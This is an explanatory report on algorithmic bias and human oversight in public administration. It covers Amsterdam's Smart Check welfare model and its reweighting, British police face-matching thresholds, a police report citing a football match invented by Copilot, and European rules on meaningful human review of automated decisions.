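The city's remedy was to change how much each old investigation counted when the model learned. It gave more weight to Western applicants whom staff had judged worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whom they had not, and less weight to the other two combinations. A common formula for such weights is

weight = (share of files from the group × share of files with the result) / share of files with both.

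In an invented example, a city has 900 old files, 600 from Western applicants and 300 from non-Western applicants. Staff had judged 50% of the Western files and 80% of the non-Western files worth investigating, which is 60% of all the files.

| | Files | Weight | Count after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.8 | 240 |
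| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.75 | 180 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 2 | 120 |

For the first row, the calculation is (600/900 × 540/900) / (300/900) = 1.2. After weighting, 60% of the files in each group count as worth investigating.

Nationality is not an input, so the weights can only work through the inputs that remain. Suppose 200 of the non-Western applicants but only 100 of the Western ones had many addresses on file. Suppose too that within each group, people with many addresses were no more likely than others to be worth investigating. The number of addresses then predicts the result only because it stands in for nationality:

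| | Worth investigating, original files | Worth investigating, weighted files |
|---|---|---|
| Many addresses | 210 of 300 (70%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Few addresses | 330 of 600 (55%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |

A model trained on the original files would treat having many addresses as a warning sign, but one trained on the weighted files would not. Weighting the files is more thorough than deleting a variable, as the Dutch probation service did with migration background in OxRec, because it also weakens the effect of proxies for that variable.

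The example also shows two dangers. First, the weights raise the scores of people with few addresses, most of whom are Western. With a threshold of 0.56, the original model would flag only people with many addresses, while the reweighted one would flag everyone. A real model with 15 inputs would shift less abruptly, but its threshold may still need to change with the weights. Second, 60 files now count as 120, so a few unusual cases among them could distort the result.

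Reweighting also assumes that the model should not learn the difference between the groups. The weights help to correct the earlier officials' judgments if those officials were too suspicious of non-Western applicants, but they make the predictions less accurate if the difference was real.

On the older applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew, to the parents' disadvantage.

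Amsterdam stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose applications better than staff did. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes both claims but lists the tool as out of use.

### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. The city's own pages date the pilot from April to July or August, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. People the model flagged could now face a real investigation. One employee first checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision. The city wrote instructions and trained staff to avoid automation bias.

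The bias returned in the opposite direction:

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before Smart Check | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, older applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, older applications | Little difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city replied that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

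Accounts of the model's performance conflict. The journalists found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was supposed to flag fewer, and that its flags were hardly more likely to lead to a justified investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam's summary of the city's final evaluation reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Both could be true if the city counted false positives as a share of flags and the improvement was small. The journalists' account rests on more detailed evidence, since the city ran their tests on its own data and gave them the totals for each group.

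Even the comparison with caseworkers is uncertain. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model, which would allow a direct comparison. But Lighthouse Reports wrote that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. In that case, any difference from earlier years could reflect a change in the applicants.

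The pilot was also poorly suited to finding omission errors. Staff checked every flagged application, but unflagged ones went to income officers, who could choose whether to refer them to investigators. If those officers were less careful because the model had not flagged an application, the city would have missed incorrect applications and counted them as sound.

### Why the correction failed on new applications

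The evidence doesn't establish that reweighting caused the new bias against Dutch people by overcorrecting the original bias against foreigners. The reversal that Lighthouse Reports describes is between the original model on older applications and the reweighted model on new ones, so both the model and the applicants had changed. A better test would compare the two versions on the same pilot applications, which is possible because the city supplied results for both.

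The reweighting probably did not cause the reversal between men and women. The city had not reweighted by sex, and after it corrected for nationality, the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women in the older data. Either something else had changed by the pilot, or the earlier difference was partly chance.

Chance could easily matter with so few cases. Suppose the pilot had equal numbers of men and women and the model wrongly flagged 100 people. A 22% gap would mean about 55 women and 45 men, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. With 400 wrong flags, the same gap would mean about 220 women and 180 men, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in twenty. Small numbers may explain why the city's evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive while the journalists reported a clear reversal.

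The pilot population also differed from the training data. Staff had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, because the data contained only people already chosen for investigation. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7%, which would be about 112 of the 1,600 pilot applications. If 93% of the applications were sound and the model wrongly flagged 26% of those, its original rate for Dutch applicants, it would have made almost 390 errors. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

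The labels are another possible cause. Sennay Ghebreab, whose Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam advised the city, warned that a model trained on past investigations would learn any bias in them. If officials had more often been wrong about one ethnic group, the model could learn that this group commits more fraud. The city's comparison makes the simple version of this explanation less likely, because caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch people more often, while the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people more often. In the pilot, the model's errors were skewed toward the same groups as the caseworkers'. Perhaps something in the applications of Dutch people and women led both the model and caseworkers to flag them, or perhaps staff judged flagged applications from those groups differently.

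The figures are somewhat uncertain. When the city repeated parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its results for the reweighted model also differed slightly from those in its bias report, although the overall pattern was the same.

### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. It could continue only if the city could rule out unintended discrimination, and the city could not. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The council supported the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

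Proving the absence of discrimination is a very strict requirement for a sample of 1,600. Even a perfectly fair model would have produced some differences between groups by chance. The city could have set a maximum acceptable gap beforehand and calculated how many applications it needed to detect a gap that large. More data would have reduced the uncertainty, but collecting it would have exposed real applicants for longer to a model that seemed no better than the caseworkers.

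### Safeguard or mistaken idea

The pilot's defenders say it did what a pilot should do. The city checked the model before full use, disclosed it to journalists, and stopped when it failed. This compares well with HMRC, which expanded its use of travel data before it had any results from its changed process. The pilot may still have harmed people, since those wrongly flagged could face real checks.

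Some people who worked on or studied Smart Check think the city held the model to a higher standard than its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it was also a decision to return to a biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Without the project, the city might not have measured that bias.

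The critics did not accept that a better version would have solved the problem. In March 2022, before the first bias test, the Participation Council advised the city to stop. It argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had always regarded the existing process as discriminatory too, so the caseworkers' bias did not persuade her that the city needed a model.

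Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that fairness between two groups does not guarantee fairness within them. A model might treat migrants and Dutch people equally overall but still wrongly flag migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, so the city would find it harder to tell bias from chance. He also questioned whether a government should use past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and suggested an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

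De Zwart's objection to prediction applies partly to caseworkers, who also rely on experience of past applicants when deciding whom to suspect. His practical objection is harder to answer, because the city needed to show that Smart Check was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment, and the pilot gave little evidence of that. People who depend on benefits may remain opposed even to a more accurate tool. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which the prospect of a right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

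Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers and promised a report on human bias in the process, but postponed the report several times. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city acknowledged that it could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has some. A second person checks each decision, and the city planned to check some applications at random as well as those that raise suspicion. Random checks would show how often applications that nobody suspects are wrong, which neither the caseworkers' files nor Smart Check's training data could show. But the city would need many of them. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 cases, too few to compare nationalities, or men and women, reliably.

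## Two errors in British police analytics, in face matching and in an intelligence report

British police chiefs learned in 2024 that their face-matching software wrongly picked out Black and Asian people more often than white people. They raised the threshold for a match, a simpler correction than Amsterdam's attempt to reweight the files its model learned from. The higher threshold reduced the bias, but they reversed the change within weeks because forces were getting fewer leads. A year later, West Midlands Police argued for a ban on visiting football fans using a report that cited a football match invented by a text generator. Police can filter face-matching results by score, but generated text usually has no equivalent, and a false sentence can look just like a true one.

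### How a face search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they detain. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, called a probe image, from a source such as CCTV or a doorbell camera. Software from the German company Cognitec compares it with the custody images, and a trained operator checks the possible matches. If the operator confirms one, an investigating officer also reviews it. Police must treat a match as intelligence and look for other evidence before acting on it.

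The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns only the people whose scores exceed the threshold. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Scores from different products are not comparable. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, reports a threshold of 0.6 for some live street cameras, but that figure cannot be used to determine the right threshold for this database.

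Police searches on the system rose from nearly 20,000 in 2021 to 85,000 in 2022, after an upgrade to the algorithm, according to Wilding (2026) in *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The number has since passed 300,000 a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

### What the laboratory tests showed

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests with photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. The researchers searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

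With no threshold, the best match was the right person in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold the software also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database, and all of those are wrong. The results therefore depend heavily on the setting:

| Threshold | Right person missed, per 1,000 searches for people in the database | Wrong person returned, per 1,000 searches for people not in it |
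|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

At a match threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong person in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. This gap came mainly from Black women, whose rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. The rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over.

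Newspapers reported that wrong matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. The gap is real, but the multiple is very uncertain. The rate for white people equals its standard error, as it would if only one white volunteer had any wrong matches. One more or one fewer such volunteer would change the multiple enormously.

A wrong match harms someone whose photograph is already in the database, usually a person of the same ethnicity and sex as the suspect. The laboratory also calculated that if searches followed the pattern of arrests, about 56% of the people wrongly returned as the top match at a threshold of 0.70 would be Black or Asian, although these groups made up less than 18% of the arrests in the calculation. The share would probably be lower in practice, because two-thirds of the people in the test database were Black or Asian.

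The test rates do not apply directly to police searches. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so any face has many more chances to resemble a stranger's. CCTV images are also often worse than the test photographs, so true matches may score lower.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates police forces, have refused to say what threshold police use. However, the Home Office says that at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

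### What a higher threshold gains and loses

Suppose police make 2,000 searches for Black suspects and 2,000 for white suspects, and that half of each group are in the database. The laboratory's rates would give these results:

| Threshold | Wrong matches, Black | Wrong matches, white | Missed matches, Black | Missed matches, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 237 | 24 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 55 | Under 1 | 8 | 13 |
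| 0.85 | 6 | 0 | 32 | 31 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 131 | 87 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 prevents about 49 wrong matches, nearly all of them for Black people, but loses 42 true ones. Raising it again to 0.90 prevents only six more wrong matches and loses another 155 true ones, which may benefit guilty suspects but not their victims. It also creates a new disparity, because the software now misses more Black suspects than white ones.

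Whether a higher threshold reduces the disparity also depends on how one measures it. When the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.80, the ratio of the wrong-match rate for Black people to the rate for white people rises from about 10 to about 140, but the gap between the rates falls from 21 percentage points to about 5.5. Both groups also get fewer wrong matches, so an agency that looked only at the ratio could reject a change that helped both.

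### The higher threshold and its reversal

The Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024, and ministers first heard of the bias that October, according to a written answer by the policing minister, Jones (2026), in *Police*. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had learned of it in September. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men and differences between racial groups.

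The NPCC ordered a higher threshold. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the change significantly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results of little use, and the NPCC restored the old threshold the following month. According to Biometric Update's account of a later inspection, the NPCC told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and reversed it later that month.

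At 25,000 searches a month, the fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. These percentages do not show how many true leads police lost, because a possible match may be the wrong person. On the laboratory's images, the software still found 92% of the people in the database at a threshold of 0.90. If police images were as clear and the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, almost all the lost results would have been wrong. With blurred CCTV images, police probably lost many true leads too. To find out how many, the NPCC would have needed to follow up a sample of the lost matches.

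DESIblitz reports that Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the NPCC, said the decision "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from dangerous people. She and the Home Office argue that trained staff check every match. The NPCC reissued training and guidance after the bias became known. Pete Fussey, who formerly reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

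Blakeman's argument is stronger for serious crimes, where a missed lead could leave a violent offender free, than for routine theft. The laboratory says the right threshold may vary with the use, so police could have kept the lower threshold for the most serious cases and used a higher one for the rest.

### Checks by eye

The laboratory did not test whether officers filter out the software's wrong matches. Filtering them out is difficult because the software selects the people in a very large database who look most like the suspect. An officer looking at a face the computer has proposed may also look for similarities more than differences.

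In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he spent almost ten hours in custody. Choudhury, who has a beard, says the man in the footage was clean-shaven and looked about ten years younger. Thames Valley Police acknowledged that bias in the facial recognition software may have played a part, but said officers had made their own visual assessment after the match. The force denied that the arrest was unlawful.

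If Choudhury's description is accurate, the two pictures contained evidence against the match, and the case fits automation bias. The officers may also simply have compared two unfamiliar faces badly.

Another case looks less like deference to the software. South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man wrongly arrested after face-matching software ranked him 32nd in a list of suggested matches. An officer who followed that ranking would have started with a higher-ranked candidate.

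The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published a review of these searches in November 2026. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* warns that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action.

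A Home Office survey of 779 database users supports this. A match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so these shares may not be typical.

According to the NPCC's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests up to November 2025. That was weak evidence of safety, because few forces were checking properly. LBC reports that 22 forces had failed to submit a complete audit return and seven had no auditor. The inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

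### The regulator's response and the replacement

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. She asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Elected police and crime commissioners also criticised the "in-built bias" in the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, by Preston, Lowe and colleagues.

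In August 2026, the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* summarised audits of five police forces. The auditors found some good practice, including a documented lawful basis for the searches in general, but they also found that compliance was inconsistent and that significant improvements were needed.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. Jones (2025), writing in *Police* in December, expected operational tests in early 2026. By November 2026, the government planned to make the algorithm available to police forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The government also proposed a law on police facial recognition and an independent body that could pause deployments.

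The new algorithm may solve much of the problem, but police will still have to choose a threshold. The Home Office says only that police can use the algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". If forces again find that a fair setting produces too few leads, they will face the same pressure to lower the threshold.

### The football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had recommended that away fans get no tickets. The force supported this with an intelligence report for the local safety advisory group, which considers the risks of large public events. The report cited an earlier Maccabi match that had never taken place.

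The chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI. Weeks later he admitted in a letter to MPs that the false claim came from Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that generates text, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is often called a hallucination.

By Guildford's admission, the error arose inside the force, where staff used Copilot while preparing the intelligence. Whoever added the claim had the first chance to catch it, followed by anyone who approved the report. The advisory group could also have questioned it. None of them would have needed specialist knowledge, because past football results are public and take minutes to check. By comparison, a Dutch probation officer had almost no way of noticing that OxRec used the wrong formula.

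The false match may have gone undetected because it looked like ordinary police intelligence. Once staff had copied it into a report, readers had no reason to think a computer had generated it. The force did not identify the source even while MPs were asking about AI, which suggests that staff had not kept a clear record of where the claim came from.

### How much the false match mattered

The home secretary asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the force's intelligence. Inspectors received about 200 documents from the force, Birmingham City Council and other bodies (HMICFRS, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, 2026). The chief inspector, Sir Andy Cooke, concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the recommendation to exclude away fans (Jacques, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, 2026).

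Much of Cooke's criticism concerned a real match in Amsterdam. In a passage quoted by Campaign Against Antisemitism (2026), he found that the force had portrayed the disorder there and the part Maccabi supporters played in it as "greater than it really was". He found this regardless of any misunderstanding about what Dutch police had said.

The invented match was therefore one part of a case that the force had also exaggerated in other ways. Without it, the force would probably still have made the same recommendation, because the overstated account of Amsterdam would have remained. But the match added to the advisory group's apparent evidence of a pattern, and it may have made the real disorder seem less exceptional.

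The UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee drew on the inspectorate's findings in a separate report. The MPs found that the force had relied on false AI-generated information to support its claim that the fans were high risk, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI to justify ban*. They also recommended removing politicians from safety advisory groups, which would address political pressure on such decisions but would not improve the accuracy of the police intelligence.

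Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood declared that she had lost confidence in Guildford, the first such declaration about a police leader in two decades. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reports that the inspectorate did not find that antisemitism had motivated the force.

Scott Green, who became acting chief constable, accepted the inspectorate's findings in full. He suspended Copilot and referred the force to the police conduct watchdog, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. Suspending Copilot prevents that particular mistake from recurring, but staff could still exaggerate another police force's account.

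### Automation bias or confirmation bias

The false match was a commission error and meets part of the definition of automation bias, because the force used a machine's output that readily available information would have contradicted. The evidence does not establish why nobody checked.

Two comparisons would help to separate the explanations. If staff would have accepted a Copilot description of a peaceful match with Maccabi fans just as readily, they trusted the tool whatever it produced, which points to automation bias. If they would have accepted the violent match from a colleague without checking it, the source made little difference, and confirmation bias or general carelessness is the better explanation. Staff might also have trusted Copilot only when it supported the ban, which would be close to selective adherence.

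Cooke's findings favour confirmation bias as the main cause, because the force also exaggerated the Amsterdam disorder, for which it had human sources. Automation bias may still have contributed when someone accepted Copilot's text. But automation bias explains the advisory group's conduct poorly if its members thought the police had gathered and checked the intelligence. In that case they trusted the police, and a warning about overreliance on AI would not have led them to question the claim.

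### Counting errors in generated summaries

One invented match cannot show how often generated text misleads officials. Calculating an error rate would require carefully checking each of a known number of generated documents against its sources.

The error rate would also depend on whether it counted individual statements or whole summaries. Suppose a tool summarises a long interview in 40 statements, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. About 1% of statements would be false, but about 33% of summaries would contain at least one false statement (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%). A department could truthfully report either figure, so an agency comparing tools would need to know which was being reported.

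Missing facts are harder to count than invented ones. An official can check a suspicious sentence against the page it came from, but if a summary leaves out an applicant's account of torture, nothing in the summary prompts that check. Finding the omission requires reading the full interview, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. An evaluation that measured only the accuracy of each sentence would miss such errors.

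## Human review as a legal safeguard

British police chiefs defended face matching partly by pointing out that trained staff check every match. European law relies heavily on the same safeguard and often lets a public body use a score in a serious decision if a person reviews it. Human review is meant to correct machine errors, but it can miss them or introduce new ones.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

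Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or a law authorises it.

The word "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that, read literally, the rule doesn't cover a decision with even nominal human involvement. This gives agencies a reason to have someone approve the computer's output without examining it. Green also argues that the right to request human intervention afterwards is a weak protection, because people must know about it and use it after the decision has already harmed them.

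In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no useful explanation, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores and SCHUFA denied making the decision.

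Public bodies often divide work in the same way, with one calculating a score and another making the decision. But the Court gave no percentage for "strongly". A high rate of agreement, like that between Dutch probation officers and OxRec, is not enough on its own to show strong reliance, because officials may agree with a score without relying on it.

### Meaningful involvement in Dutch and British rules

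In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on what makes human intervention meaningful. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid used it to assess OxRec and quoted its warning that people often overestimate how accurate algorithms are. In separate advice on tools that select cases, the authority wrote that an official must be able to judge whether a particular case was rightly selected. The official therefore has to know how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. The officials who reviewed childcare benefit applications without seeing why the model had selected them could not have met this standard.

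The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", which ministers can define in regulations. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, with stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

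The new test could be hard to apply to HMRC's child benefit suspensions, which staff made manually but without checking payroll records. A court might find that this was not meaningful involvement. Even then, the Act's main remedy would be a right to object, which claimants could use only after their payments had stopped.

### The AI Act's duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in policing and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must choose overseers with the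 necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Overseers who are aware of a bias can still be affected by it, and a breach would be hard to prove. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, overseers are responsible for detecting discriminatory outcomes as well as errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses hiring to show why this complicates matters. An overseer cannot simply apply the developer's statistical measure of fairness, because EU discrimination law depends more on context and on judges' intuition. It is difficult to show that the machine improperly influenced a decision if nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been.

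For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National law can exempt the police. In Skitka's research, students who shared responsibility for monitoring in pairs made as many errors as students working alone. A second check is more promising if the checkers work separately, as the Act requires, and probably works best if neither knows the other's answer.

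These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### OxRec and the limits of the AI Act

Article 14 applies only to tools that count as AI systems. The Dutch probation service told the Inspectorate that OxRec was not one because it did not keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate replied that the Act's definition treats this ability as optional. The definition does require inference, meaning the system works out from its input how to produce an output. The Inspectorate considered that OxRec met this requirement because its developers had used a computer to derive its weights from the records of Swedish prisoners.

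Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, find this reasoning convincing at first sight but consider the question open. The researchers who built OxRec chose its variables and how to combine them, and the computer estimated only the weights. A neural network, by contrast, might identify young suspects with many convictions as a separate risk group without researchers specifying it. But some common spam filters also only estimate weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists generally call them machine learning. The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad definition but are not binding, so the Court of Justice will have to decide.

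The Inspectorate did not class the three tools for sexual offences as AI, because people had devised their scoring rules. Article 14 would therefore not apply to them, although the Inspectorate saw the same risk of automation bias. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this distinction too, since the exemption for rules written by people seems meant for simple tasks such as sorting a database. They warn that a broad definition of AI could turn the Act into a regulation of statistics, affecting schools, banks and hospitals. A narrow one would exclude scores that can influence whether someone goes to prison. Article 22 of the GDPR avoids this problem because it depends on how a decision is made and how it affects a person, not on whether the software counts as AI.

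OxRec's legality also depends on human judgement. The AI Act bans systems that predict crime based solely on profiling. At first sight, the Inspectorate thought OxRec fell under this ban, but it concluded that the system was high-risk instead because officers also make their own assessment. Yet the Inspectorate also found that these officers did not know enough about OxRec to judge when it was less reliable.

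If OxRec is a high-risk system, most of the duties will not apply to the service until 2 August 2030, because the Act gives public authorities extra time for systems already in use. A significant redesign can end this grace period early, so an agency has some reason to postpone the kind of retraining the Inspectorate recommended.

The service had also neglected the GDPR, which already applied. For profiling of this kind, the law requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's privacy. The service had assessed its advice process as a whole, but the assessment did not mention the algorithms.

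### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, while others stressed human discretion or called for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that nearly all the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies expect. People follow bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice, and their overrides tend to make decisions worse. For example, London police officers who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were.

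Green argues that a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed tool seem acceptable. His main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The court let judges consider COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory because a score must influence the judge if it is meant to improve sentencing, and there is no reason to use one that may only support a sentence the judge would have reached anyway.

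Green's evidence predates several of the better field studies, and his claim about human ability now looks too broad. Judges' overrides have often been poor, but child-protection screeners in Allegheny County investigated many families whose displayed scores were mistakenly low. Green mentions the Allegheny result but gives more weight to studies that found the opposite.

Simple arithmetic helps explain how the same reviewer can improve one tool's decisions and worsen another's. Suppose a tool gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of these, removing 20 errors, but also overturns 3% of the 950 correct results, adding about 29. The total rises from 50 to about 59. If the tool had got 200 cases wrong, the same reviewer would have removed 80 errors and added 24, reducing the total to 144. In general, if e is the tool's error rate, c the share of wrong results that the reviewer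 corrects and w the share of right results that the reviewer overturns, review reduces the number of errors only if

ec > (1 − e)w.

If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, human review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers correct its wrong outputs at more than 19 times the rate at which they change correct outputs to wrong ones. An agency might still want review that doesn't meet this threshold if the errors it removes are false accusations of fraud and the ones it adds are small overpayments.

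The example also shows a problem with judging reviewers by how often they disagree with the tool. Green notes that several guidance documents treat very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is automated in practice. But a perfect reviewer of the more accurate tool would agree with it 95% of the time, and pressuring that reviewer to disagree more often would only add errors.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. HMRC's experience suggests that such approval could become outdated. Its pilot provided evidence for the travel data match, but HMRC then changed the process, so approval based on the pilot would have applied to a process no longer in use. Any approval would need to lapse when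 the agency makes a major change.

### Who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they could barely control. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in her account absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009. Green similarly argues that human oversight rules in government move responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to front-line staff with little power over it.

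Officials can also use the machine to protect themselves. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Albright gives a similar explanation for why Kentucky judges followed lenient recommendations. An official who agrees with a score may feel safe until it turns out to be wrong, and then learn that the decision was formally theirs. When asked about OxRec, Dutch state secretaries stressed that probation advice always rested on human judgement, although officers had no way to see that the software was using the wrong formula.

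The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns against using human oversight to deflect accountability. It accepts that merely adding a person to the process is unlikely to prevent harm, but argues that oversight can be meaningful if organisations structure it carefully around the limits of both the system and its users.

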